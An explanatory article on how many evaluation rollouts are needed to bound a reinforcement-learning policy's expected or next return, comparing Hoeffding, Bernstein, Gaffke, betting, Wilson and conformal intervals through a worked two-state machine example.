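# How many evaluation rollouts are needed to bound a reinforcement-learning policy's return

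## What does an evaluation of a policy measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Engineers evaluate a policy by running it several times, adding up the reward from each run and averaging the totals. The totals vary because the environment is random and the policy may be too, so the average is an estimate. Probability theory gives limits on its error and on the number of runs needed to bring that error below a chosen size. These limits differ a great deal depending on which quantity the evaluator wants to know.

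### States, rewards and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *Lecture 5* (Krishnamurthy, 2022) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution for the start state. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Rewards here lie between 0 and a known maximum, $R_{\max}$. Setting the minimum to 0 loses no generality when rollouts have a fixed length, because adding a constant to every reward shifts all returns by the same amount and does not change the differences between them.

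When the policy is fixed, the states form an ordinary Markov chain. If the policy $\pi$ always takes action $\pi(s)$ in state $s$, the next state $s'$ has probability $P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))$. If the policy randomises, this probability is averaged over its actions. This description doesn't apply to a program that is still learning, because its policy changes while it runs.

A rollout is one run of the policy from a start state, and its return is the total reward it collects. Over $T$ steps with rewards $r_0, \dots, r_{T-1}$ the finite-horizon return is

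$$G_T = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t ,$$

which lies between 0 and $T R_{\max}$. The discounted return multiplies each reward by a discount factor $\gamma < 1$ for every step of delay:

$$G^{\gamma} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t .$$

The discounted return can never exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, however long the rollout. Stopping after $T$ steps omits at most $\gamma^T R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ of the return, which is about 0.004 when $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $T = 1{,}000$.

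Both returns are random quantities, and the mean of each is its expected return. The long-run average reward is a plain number:

$$J = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}[G_T] .$$

$J$ can depend on the start state if the chain has separate regions that it never leaves once inside. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan, 2024) restricts its average-reward results to policies for which $J$ is the same from every start state. Without that restriction, one long rollout could measure only the average reward in the region it entered.

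### A machine that works half the time

For example, a machine might be either working, with reward 1 per step, or broken, with reward 0. Under a fixed maintenance policy, it switches state with probability 0.1 at each step. The switching probability is the same in both states, so the machine works half the time in the long run and $J = 0.5$.

Over 1,000 steps, the expected return is 500 if a fair coin decides the start state and 502.5 if the machine starts in working order. The difference is small because the effect of the start state fades over time. The numbers below assume the coin toss. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected discounted return is 50 (52.4 from a working start, 47.6 from a broken one).

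The return simply counts the steps on which the machine works. Statisticians call the law of such a count the Markov binomial distribution, and Dekking and Kong (2011), in *Multimodality of the Markov binomial distribution*, give a closed formula for its variance. For this machine it reduces to

$$\operatorname{Var}(G_T) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[\,9T - 40\,(1 - 0.8^T)\right],$$

which is 2,240 at $T = 1{,}000$, a standard deviation of 47.3. A thousand independent coin tosses would have a standard deviation of only 15.8. The machine's return varies three times as much because its states persist: a spell of work or of breakdown lasts ten steps on average, so good and bad luck come in blocks.

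The distribution of the return is close to a bell curve for long rollouts but can look quite different for short ones. Over ten steps, the two most likely returns are 0 and 10, at 19% each, while the expected return of 5 occurs in about 7% of rollouts.

Suppose an engineer runs the machine five times for 1,000 steps and records returns of 468, 541, 437, 489 and 430, which average 473. A colleague runs the same machine under the same maintenance rule and gets 552, 498, 571, 463 and 531, which average 523. These returns are invented, but all ten lie within 1.5 standard deviations of 500. About one in ten pairs of five-rollout evaluations of this machine will differ by 50 or more, so someone who saw only the averages could wrongly conclude that the colleague used a better maintenance rule.

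Scores from real evaluations vary in the same way. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) reports a test of one model on 54 variants of robot tasks, with 50 rollouts of each. It then draws smaller samples from this pool 10,000 times to estimate how much the score from a smaller evaluation would vary. Even with six rollouts per variant, or 324 episodes in all, the middle 95% of scores ran from 30.65 to 38.51, around a full-pool score of 34.59. Scores from new rollouts would vary slightly more, because the six rollouts are drawn without replacement from a pool of only 50.

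Few published tests are that large. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on robot hands. Of the 89 with a real-robot experiment, 19 don't state the number of trials. Among the 39 that give a count for each task or condition, the most common count is 10 and the median is 15. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, also uses 10 episodes per task and reports a resulting uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time. It recommends at least 100 episodes for any conclusion about a single task.

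### Three gaps

The question "How far off can the result be?" has at least three meanings, and people often answer one when they need the answer to another.

The gap between a single return and the expected return, $G - \mathbb{E}[G]$, has a typical size of 47 for the machine. This size depends on the machine and its policy, so more evaluation doesn't change it.

The average of $n$ returns differs from the expected return by $\bar{G}_n - \mathbb{E}[G]$, which is the error of the evaluation itself. For independent rollouts, the standard deviation of this error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one return. It goes to zero slowly as $n$ grows, and each additional correct digit requires a hundred times as many rollouts.

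The remaining meaning concerns the return of a future rollout. An evaluator who has $n$ rollouts and wants to bound the next return has to allow for both the error of the average and the randomness of the new rollout. If the evaluator uses the average as the prediction, the prediction error has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$, which falls towards $\sigma$ as $n$ grows but never below it.

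| Rollouts $n$ | Standard deviation of the average | Standard deviation of the miss on the next return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3 | 66.9 |
| 5 | 21.2 | 51.8 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 47.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 47.3 |

After 10,000 rollouts, the engineer knows the expected return to within about one unit, but can predict little more about tomorrow's return than that it will probably fall between 400 and 600. Someone who runs 10,000 such machines can accept this uncertainty because their total return depends on the average, but the owner of a single machine may care much more about the next return.

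Statisticians have separate names for the corresponding intervals. In the definitions of Luko and Brown (2024), a confidence interval is for an unknown parameter such as a mean, a prediction interval is for one or more future observations, and a tolerance interval is meant to capture a stated share of the population. Under the usual assumption of a normal distribution, a prediction interval is always wider than a confidence interval for the mean at the same confidence level and sample size. Reinforcement-learning papers do not always distinguish these intervals, and a shaded band on a plot may show a standard deviation or a confidence interval. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) reports confidence intervals to show the uncertainty of the mean, and notes that a standard deviation measures something different.

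The word "run" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a training run or a rollout of a finished policy. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about spread, that confidence intervals shrink to zero with more runs while standard deviations and tolerance intervals do not, but its runs are training runs, each of which produces a new policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) also uses the word for training runs, and criticises the field for comparing average scores from a handful of them without accounting for uncertainty. Repeated training measures how reliable a learning algorithm is, whereas repeated rollouts measure a single policy and, however many there are, can't show what a second training run would have produced. The same arithmetic applies to both as long as the runs are independent.

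### Tolerance and failure probability

No finite number of rollouts makes an error impossible. The machine could, in principle, stay broken for all 1,000 steps of every rollout. A guarantee therefore needs two numbers: a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the error the evaluator will accept, and a failure probability $\delta$, the accepted chance that the stated bound is wrong. For the average return it reads

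$$\Pr\left( \left|\bar{G}_n - \mathbb{E}[G]\right| \le \varepsilon \right) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

The tolerance is in units of reward. For the machine, $\varepsilon = 10$ means ten working steps in a thousand, or 0.01 on the scale of $J$. The probability applies to the whole procedure of running $n$ rollouts and computing a bound. With $\delta = 0.05$, if a thousand engineers each carried out the evaluation, on average at most fifty would get a wrong bound, and they could not tell from their own data that it was wrong.

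A bound on a policy's return can come with a stronger or a weaker guarantee. Under the stronger one, the chance of a wrong bound is at most $\delta$ for every sample size $n$, even $n = 2$. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) adopts this definition for tests of real robots. The paper also notes that when scores lie between 0 and 1, the interval from 0 to 1 trivially satisfies the definition, so the challenge is to make the interval narrow. Under the weaker guarantee, the chance of a wrong bound approaches $\delta$ as $n$ grows, but could be anything at a given $n$. The familiar "average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" has only this weaker guarantee, because it relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the distribution of the average of many independent returns approaches a bell curve.

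The machine example shows how the limit can mislead. If the machine starts in working order and runs for five steps, it works throughout with probability $0.9^4$, about 66%. In about 12% of five-rollout evaluations, every rollout therefore returns exactly 5. The sample standard deviation is then zero, and the "95% interval" shrinks to the single point 5, which excludes the expected return of 4.18. These cases alone make the interval wrong more than twice as often as the nominal 5%.

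Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, describe the same collapse in tests of language models, where each question is right or wrong much as a rollout succeeds or fails. In their simulations, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. That shortfall is modest, but skewed returns can cause larger errors. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a standard deep-learning algorithm, on a small navigation task where about 5% of training runs performed very badly. A set of ten runs contains no bad ones about 60% of the time, and the experimenter then sees a high average with a small spread and no sign of a problem.

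The safer guarantee requires more runs. To detect a difference between DQN and a rival algorithm in that example, Patterson and colleagues needed as many as 1,000 runs with an interval valid at every sample size, but 30 with a resampling method that is only approximately valid. Much of the theory of these bounds is an attempt to reduce this roughly thirtyfold difference.

### How many of what?

"How many rollouts are needed?" has no single answer, then, even for a two-state machine. It splits into questions such as these:

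- How many rollouts put the average return within $\varepsilon$ of the expected return, with probability at least $1 - \delta$? Does the number fall if the returns turn out to vary little?
- How many rollouts must an engineer see before stating a range for the next return, and how wide does that range have to be?
- How far can one return of $T$ steps stray from its expected value? Here the steps depend on each other, and the usual tool is the martingale, a running sum of surprises that average to zero.
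- Can one rollout of 100,000 steps stand in for a hundred rollouts of 1,000? That depends on mixing, the speed at which the chain forgets where it started. Counting dependent results as independent makes the uncertainty look too small, a risk that *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) points out for factory robots whose every job begins in the state the last one left behind.
- May the engineer watch the results come in and stop once they look clear? A bound that is valid at each $n$ separately does not allow it, since every extra look is another chance to be wrong.
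- How many rollouts does it take to tell which of two policies has the higher expected return, if the true gap is, say, 10 steps in 1,000?

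## How many rollouts fix the average return?

Suppose an engineer wants to estimate the machine's expected return over 1,000 steps to within 20, and accepts a 5% chance of a wrong answer. This takes between 22 and 4,612 rollouts, depending on the method, and the method that needs only 22 gives the weakest guarantee. Methods that assume only a known range of returns need between about 100 and 4,612, depending on how well they use the data.

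All the methods below assume that the $n$ returns are independent draws from one distribution, so each rollout needs a fresh start state and fresh randomness. The engineer also has to fix $n$ in advance, because checking the results repeatedly as rollouts come in raises the error rate. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) shows this by simulation.

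Rollouts that come in groups are often not independent. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal et al., 2026) studies AI agents that operate phone apps. Its benchmark contains many tasks, each task has several configurations (different data, a different look, a different opening screen), and the agent attempts each configuration several times. In simulations, an interval that allowed only for variation between repeated attempts contained the true overall score 17% of the time. Coverage rose to 56% when the interval also allowed for variation between configurations, and reached 95% only when it included variation between tasks as well. Twenty rollouts on one task are good evidence about that task, but they may be little better than a single rollout for estimating performance across tasks.

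### The range alone

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, assumes independence and a known range $R$, the largest possible return minus the smallest. For the machine $R = 1{,}000$.

The proof works with an exponential of the error. Write $\mu$ for the expected return and take any $\lambda > 0$. The average exceeds $\mu$ by $\varepsilon$ or more exactly when $e^{\lambda \sum (G_i - \mu)}$ is at least $e^{\lambda n \varepsilon}$. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches some level is at most its mean divided by that level. Since the rollouts are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means:

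$$\Pr(\bar G_n - \mu \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon} \left( \mathbb{E}\, e^{\lambda (G - \mu)} \right)^n .$$

Hoeffding showed that the expectation on the right is at most $e^{\lambda^2 R^2/8}$ for any return with range $R$. The choice $\lambda = 4\varepsilon/R^2$ then makes the bound as small as possible, namely $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/R^2}$. The same argument covers errors in the other direction, so the chance of an error of either sign is at most twice this. Setting that equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

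$$n \ge \frac{R^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} .$$

For the machine, this is $1{,}000^2 \times 3.689 / 800$, or 4,612 rollouts. Reducing $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% only roughly doubles the number, while halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples it. An engineer who only needs a lower bound on the expected return can assign all of $\delta$ to that side, as *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. This replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(1/\delta)$ and reduces the number from 4,612 to 3,745.

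Over $T$ steps the return has a range of $T R_{\max}$, so for a fixed tolerance in units of reward, the number of rollouts needed grows as $T^2$. If the tolerance grows in proportion to $T$, the number of rollouts stays the same. With discounting, the range is $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a range of 100, and a tolerance of 2 again requires 4,612 rollouts. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the same tolerance requires 461,110.

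These numbers are so high because the inequality has to hold for every return distribution between 0 and 1,000. The worst case is a fair coin toss between the two extremes, which has a standard deviation of 500. The machine's return has a standard deviation of 47.3, so its variance is about 112 times smaller.

### Bringing in the variance

Bernstein's inequality makes use of the variance $\sigma^2$. If no return can lie further than $b$ from the mean,

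$$\Pr\left(|\bar G_n - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2 + \tfrac{2}{3} b \varepsilon}\right), \qquad n \ge \left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{2b}{3\varepsilon}\right)\ln\frac{2}{\delta} .$$

The machine has $\sigma^2 = 2{,}240$, and $b = 500$ because its mean lies in the middle of the range. The two terms in the bracket are 11.2 and 16.7, which gives 103 rollouts. An engineer who doesn't know where the mean lies has to use $b = 1{,}000$ and needs 165 rollouts.

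Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance but not the range, gives $\sigma^2/(\delta\varepsilon^2) = 112$ rollouts, only slightly more than Bernstein's 103. Bernstein's exponential bound needs far fewer rollouts than Chebyshev's when the failure probability $\delta$ is small. At $\delta = 0.001$, Chebyshev's inequality gives 5,600 rollouts and Bernstein's gives 212.

In practice the engineer doesn't know the variance either. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, therefore describe Bernstein's inequality as an "oracle" benchmark, something for methods that estimate the variance to match. The best-known of these methods comes from Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. They first prove that the true standard deviation is unlikely to exceed the sample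 standard deviation by much, and then insert that upper limit into a Bernstein-type bound. Since either step can fail, the two share $\delta$. With $V_n$ for the sample variance, the two-sided version says that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$|\bar G_n - \mu| \le \sqrt{\frac{2 V_n \ln(4/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7 R \ln(4/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

This empirical Bernstein interval assumes only what Hoeffding's does, independence and a known range, and it is valid for every $n \ge 2$.

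The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls the penalty for estimating the variance "relatively small". For the machine, the size of that penalty depends on the tolerance. If the sample variance equals the true variance, the interval shrinks to ±20 after 697 rollouts, nearly seven times the 103 that Bernstein's inequality requires, and the second term accounts for 14.7 of the 20. The ratio falls to 2.8 at a tolerance of 2 and to 1.4 at 0.2. The second term, which contains the range, shrinks like $1/n$ and the first only like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the range eventually stops mattering, but few evaluations run enough rollouts for that to happen.

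### A loss that nobody sees

The normal interval, $\bar G_n \pm 1.96\, s/\sqrt{n}$ with $s$ the sample standard deviation, has no range term. It requires only a finite variance, but gives only the weaker, large-$n$ guarantee. For the machine, it requires $1.96^2 \times 2{,}240/400$, or 22 rollouts. The $t$ interval replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger number to allow for the error in $s$, and requires 24 rollouts. If the returns are exactly normally distributed, the $t$ interval is valid at every sample size.

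For this machine, 22 rollouts are about right because its return over 1,000 steps roughly follows a bell curve. But you can't tell from 22 returns whether a bell curve is a good fit.

Suppose a policy returns −10,000 in one rollout per 1,000 on average, and 100 in the rest. Its expected return is $0.999 \times 100 - 0.001 \times 10{,}000 = 89.9$. The chance that 200 rollouts never include the loss is $0.999^{200}$, or 82%. All 200 returns are then 100, $s$ is zero, and the interval is the single point 100. If the loss occurs once, the interval runs from about −49 to 148 and contains the expected return. The "95% interval" therefore contains the expected return only about 18% of the time. It takes 2,995 rollouts to bring the chance of never seeing the loss below 5%.

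On the same data, the empirical Bernstein interval instead runs from −419 to 100, the highest possible return. Its first term is zero because all 200 returns are identical, but with possible returns spanning a range of 10,100, its second term is 519.

That width looks excessive, but some of it is unavoidable. An outcome with probability $p$ stays out of $n$ rollouts with a chance of about $e^{-pn}$, and this is more than $\delta$ as long as $p$ is below $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. If the outcome lies at the far end of the range, it shifts the mean by up to $pR$. An interval that is to be right with probability $1-\delta$ has to leave room for an unseen shift of roughly

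$$\frac{R \ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

and the second term of Maurer and Pontil's interval has this form with a larger constant. For the rare-loss policy the necessary allowance is about 151, against the 519 that they leave. The interval could exclude 89.9 without a loss in the data only after some 10,200 rollouts, and the chance of such a lucky streak is about 1 in 28,000.

The protection depends on the engineer supplying the right range. An engineer who wrongly believes that the worst possible return is 0 will compute a narrow interval around 100 from the same 200 rollouts, and will not be able to detect the error from the data. If returns have no known limits, the range-based guarantees do not apply.

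### Success or failure

When each rollout either succeeds or fails, and rollouts are independent with the same success rate, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. Clopper and Pearson (1934) gave an exact confidence interval for the success rate in this case. Its lower end is the rate at which the observed number of successes, or more, would have probability $\delta/2$. Its upper end is the rate at which the observed number, or fewer, would have that probability. The interval contains the true success rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ for any number of rollouts $n$.

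The rare-loss policy has only two possible returns, so the exact interval applies to it too. After 200 rollouts with no loss, the loss probability could be as high as $1 - 0.025^{1/200} = 1.8\%$. The interval for the expected return is therefore −85 to 100, about a third as wide as the empirical Bernstein interval.

Robotics papers often use an approximate alternative from 1927, the Wilson interval. It still uses a bell curve but computes the standard deviation at each candidate success rate rather than at the observed rate, so the interval never shrinks to a single point. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports a policy that assembled a gear in 25 of 30 rollouts, with a Wilson interval of 66.4% to 92.7%. For the same count, the exact interval is 65.3% to 94.4%, the normal interval is 70.0% to 96.7%, and Hoeffding's is 58.5% to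 100%.

In 2005, Gaffke proposed an extension of the exact interval to returns with any values in a known range, but could not prove that it worked. Vlassis and Thomas proved that it does in 2026. To find the upper end, the engineer adds one imaginary rollout with the maximum return to the $n$ real ones. A computer then gives the $n+1$ returns random weights that add up to 1, with every set of weights equally likely, and takes the weighted average. The upper end is the value that 97.5% of such averages fall below. The lower end comes from the same procedure with an imaginary rollout at the minimum return. Like the range term, the imaginary rollout accounts for returns that the real rollouts might have missed.

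*A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) proves that the width of Gaffke's interval approaches that of the normal interval as $n$ grows, although its guarantee holds at every $n$. The rollouts must be independent and share a mean, but they don't need identical distributions. For the machine, Gaffke's interval reaches ±20 after about 100 rollouts, and the engineer doesn't need to know the variance.

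### Betting against a candidate value

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, reach similar numbers with a different method. They test a candidate value $m$ for the expected return using a hypothetical gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on every rollout that the true value is not $m$. The bets are fair if $m$ is correct, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1, and by Markov's inequality the chance that it reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Reaching that wealth is therefore good evidence against $m$, and the interval consists of the candidates for which the gambler's wealth stays below $1/\delta$.

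For the machine, suppose the candidate mean is 520. The gambler bets that returns will be lower, and each rollout multiplies the wealth by $1 + \lambda(520 - G)/1{,}000$. The stake $\lambda$ can be at most 2.08, because with a larger stake a return of 1,000 would make the wealth negative. Each side gets half of $\delta$, so wealth has to reach 40 to rule out 520. Since the true mean is 500, wealth at the maximum stake grows by about 3.7% per rollout and typically reaches 40 after 102 rollouts. In a real evaluation, the gambler doesn't know the best stake and has to choose each one from the returns so far, which takes somewhat more rollouts.

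A betting interval is valid even when the returns aren't independent, as long as each return has the same expected value given all the earlier ones and the gambler fixes each stake before seeing the result. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* uses an interval of this kind and combines it with simulated rollouts, which reduced the number of hardware trials needed by 20–25%.

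Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, prove that for large $n$ the betting interval is no wider than the Bernstein interval with known variance. At $\delta = 0.05$, this bound allows it to be up to 39% wider than the normal interval. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, base each stake on the probability, at that point, that the most powerful test for normally distributed data would end in a rejection. Their interval approaches the normal interval's width as $n$ grows and keeps its guarantee at every $n$.

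The counts below are for the machine. For methods that estimate the variance, the counts are for a sample variance equal to the true variance.

| Method | What the engineer must know | Valid at | Rollouts for ε = 20 | Rollouts for ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | range | every $n$ | 4,612 | 461,110 |
| Empirical Bernstein | range | every $n$ | 697 | 13,145 |
| Betting, best fixed stake | range | every $n$ | 102 | about 4,100 |
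| Gaffke | range | every $n$ | about 100 | about 2,700 |
| Bernstein | variance, largest distance from the mean | every $n$ | 103 | 4,747 |
| Normal | nothing further | large $n$ only | 22 | 2,152 |

### How low can the number go?

A rule that always outputs "500 ± 20" needs no rollouts and is correct for this machine. So a lower limit on $n$ makes sense only for methods whose guarantee holds for every return distribution within the range.

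No method that uses only the range of returns can reach ±20 with 22 rollouts. A second machine could behave like the first, except that 6% of its rollouts never break down and return 1,000. Its expected return would be 530. In 26% of evaluations with 22 rollouts, none of these perfect rollouts would occur, and the data would look just like the first machine's. An interval of ±20 around the average would then miss 530 unless the average happened to exceed 510. Overall, the interval would miss in more than a fifth of evaluations, when only 5% is allowed. Repeating the calculation with other shares of perfect rollouts shows that any method using only the range needs roughly 50 rollouts to reach ±20. Gaffke's interval and the betting intervals need at most about twice that many.

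The limit for small tolerances depends on the variance. Suppose two policies have bell-curve returns with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and expected returns $2\varepsilon$ apart. An answer with an error below $\varepsilon$ can't fit both, so an evaluator who can always give one must be able to tell the two policies apart. Each rollout adds $2\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$ on average to the logarithm of the odds between them, and the total has to reach about $\ln(1/\delta)$. The number of rollouts is therefore at least of the order

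$$\frac{\sigma^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} .$$

Shekhar and Ramdas use this kind of argument to derive a lower bound on the width of any valid interval for bounded data at any sample size. The bound depends on how far the mean can move before the altered distribution becomes distinguishable from the true one, so it also covers cases like the second machine. Ming and colleagues find the exact constant when $\delta$ is small but not exponentially small in $n$. Each end of a valid interval must then lie at least about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/n}$ from the mean, so $n$ must be at least about $2\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. Gaffke's interval attains this bound.

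*STaR-Bets* (2025) points out that unless the number of rollouts $n$ is well above $\ln(1/\delta)$, even the best valid interval covers almost the whole range of possible returns for some distributions. At the 5% level, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3, so no formula can give a useful guarantee from three rollouts.

### Coverage and width at small samples

*Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) compares nine intervals on returns of 0, ½ and 1. It calculates each interval's coverage without simulation error by listing every possible outcome for 3,321 distributions. The table shows a selection of the results for a target coverage of 95%. Widths are averaged over the distributions, and a width of 1 covers the whole range of returns.

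| Interval | Lowest coverage, n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 30 | Mean width, n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 97.6% | 96.3% | 95.4% | 0.648 | 0.472 | 0.268 |
| Betting (2020 version) | 99.1% | 98.2% | 94.6% | 0.797 | 0.592 | 0.323 |
| Hoeffding | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.878 | 0.728 | 0.470 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.847 |
| Student's $t$ | 6.1% | 11.8% | 31.4% | 0.619 | 0.451 | 0.251 |
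| Normal | 6.1% | 11.8% | 31.4% | 0.454 | 0.378 | 0.237 |

The betting interval's 94.6% is the result of numerical approximations in the comparison, and the method itself keeps its guarantee.

The rare-loss problem also explains the very low figures for the $t$ and normal intervals. The smallest nonzero probability in Abraham's grid is 1 in 80. An outcome that rare has a 6.1%, 11.8% and 31.4% chance of appearing at least once in 5, 10 and 30 rollouts respectively, and these are exactly the coverages in the table. When it doesn't appear, the interval has no width. A finer grid would give even lower figures.

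At ten rollouts the empirical Bernstein interval still covers the entire range for every distribution, so it is useless at these sample sizes, though it was an important step in theory. Gaffke's interval has a guarantee that the $t$ interval lacks, and it is only 5–7% wider on average. Robot evaluations commonly use 20 to 40 trials, where the choice of formula matters a good deal. Abraham has published software that computes Gaffke's interval in less than a millisecond, so convenience is no longer a strong reason to prefer the $t$ interval.

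The guarantee requires more extra rollouts when the returns vary little compared with their range. Ming and colleagues simulate a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of about 8% of the range. With 100 draws, Gaffke's interval has a mean width of 0.048, compared with 0.031 for the normal formula. With 1,000 draws, the widths are 0.0109 and 0.0097. The machine's returns are even more concentrated, with a standard deviation under 5% of the range, which is why the engineer needs about 100 rollouts for the guarantee instead of 22.

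In Ming and colleagues' simulations, Gaffke's interval was the shortest of the valid intervals tested. The comparison did not include Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas's new betting strategy, which is competitive with Gaffke's interval in their own simulations once $n$ is large enough. A version that adds a random number to the calculation is narrower than both, but two engineers with identical data can get different intervals from it.

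For success-or-failure outcomes, some recent comparisons favour the Wilson interval over the exact one. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval came close to their nominal coverage at every size. The normal interval and the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, both had too little coverage at small sizes. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval needlessly wide. D'Oro and colleagues report that with three rollouts, a typical number for computer-use agents, the normal interval contains the true success rate 25% of the time and the Wilson interval about 95%. On most configurations, their agents almost always fail or almost always succeed, so three identical results are common.

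Both studies average coverage over many success rates, which can hide rates where coverage is poor. A policy that fails in 0.55% of rollouts has a 15% chance of failing at least once in 30. Any such failure puts the lower end of the Wilson interval for the failure rate at 0.59% or more, above the true rate, so the interval's coverage for this policy is 85%. That may be acceptable for a routine comparison of success rates. But the Wilson interval is weakest at very low failure rates, so the exact interval is worth its extra width when an evaluator has to vouch for such a rate.

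## How many rollouts bound the next return?

From returns of 468, 541, 437, 489 and 430, the engineer gets a 95% $t$ interval of 417 to 529 for the expected return. Three of the colleague's five returns, 531, 552 and 571, lie outside it, although both people ran the same machine. The interval is for the mean, so it narrows with more data and contains fewer single returns. After 100 rollouts, the normal interval is about ±9 and contains around 15% of future returns. After 10,000, it is ±0.9 and contains fewer than 2%.

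Assuming a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval from the same five returns runs from 337 to 609 and contains all ten returns. But it depends on the normal distribution fitting the lower tail, which matters most to someone worried about a bad run. Sorting the returns gives bounds that require no assumption about the distribution's shape and no known range.

### Nineteen rollouts for one more

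Suppose the engineer has $n$ returns and runs one more rollout under the same conditions. Each of the $n+1$ returns is equally likely to be the lowest, so the new one is lower than all the others with probability $1/(n+1)$, or less if returns can tie. With 19 earlier rollouts, this probability is at most 1 in 20, so the smallest of the 19 returns is a 95% lower bound for the next. A 95% interval from the smallest return to the largest takes 39 rollouts.

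More generally, if $G_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ returns,

$$\Pr\left(G_{n+1} < G_{(k)}\right) \le \frac{k}{n+1} .$$

With 99 rollouts, the engineer can therefore use the fifth smallest return as the bound at the same 95% level. For the machine, using the fifth smallest of 99 returns instead of the smallest of 19 raises the average bound only slightly, from about 413 to about 421, but reduces its standard deviation from 25 to 10.

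Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, apply the same rank argument to any measure of how unusual an observation is. Their method works as follows for a lower bound on a return:

1. Use one batch of rollouts to fit a model that predicts the return from the start state.
2. Run $n$ fresh rollouts and record each shortfall, the predicted return minus the actual one.
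3. Sort the shortfalls and take number $0.95(n+1)$ from the bottom, rounded up.
4. Subtract that shortfall from the model's prediction for the next rollout.

If the model predicts the same return from every start, this bound is the same as the one from sorted returns. With 19 rollouts, step 3 then picks the largest shortfall, which comes from the smallest return. With 18, step 3 would need a nineteenth shortfall, so there is no finite bound. The bound is still valid if the model is poor, but it is loose. A good model tightens it when the expected return depends on the start state. This would hardly help with the machine over 1,000 steps, where the start state changes the expected return by only 5. It would help more over five steps, where the expected return is 4.18 from a working start and 0.82 from a broken one.

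The argument requires only that the $n+1$ rollouts be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Steps within a rollout may depend on each other. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) can therefore bound a state estimator's largest error over the sampled times in a rollout, even though errors at neighbouring times are dependent. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) handles rollouts that stop before the full return is known by replacing the true return with an approximation. This lowers coverage by at most a term that grows with the square root of the distance between the true and approximate return distributions.

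The 95% is also an average over start states. If a robot begins one rollout in twenty with the part out of reach, a valid 95% bound may fail on every one of those rollouts and hold on all the rest. If there are only a few kinds of start state, the engineer can run 19 rollouts from each kind and compute separate bounds. When start states vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage at each one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a method with that guarantee would have to include every conceivable return with probability at least 95%, because the $n$ rollouts almost certainly never began at exactly the start state in question and so can't rule out unusual returns there.

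### Fifty-nine rollouts for all the later ones

The guarantee from 19 rollouts averages over the 19 returns as well as the next one. Once the engineer has run them, the bound is fixed, and the share of future returns below it may be more or less than 5%. That share exceeds $p$ only if all $n$ returns were above the lowest fraction $p$ of the distribution, which has probability $(1-p)^n$ when returns vary continuously. For $n = 19$, more than 5% of future returns fall below the bound in 38% of evaluations, and more than 10% do in 14%.

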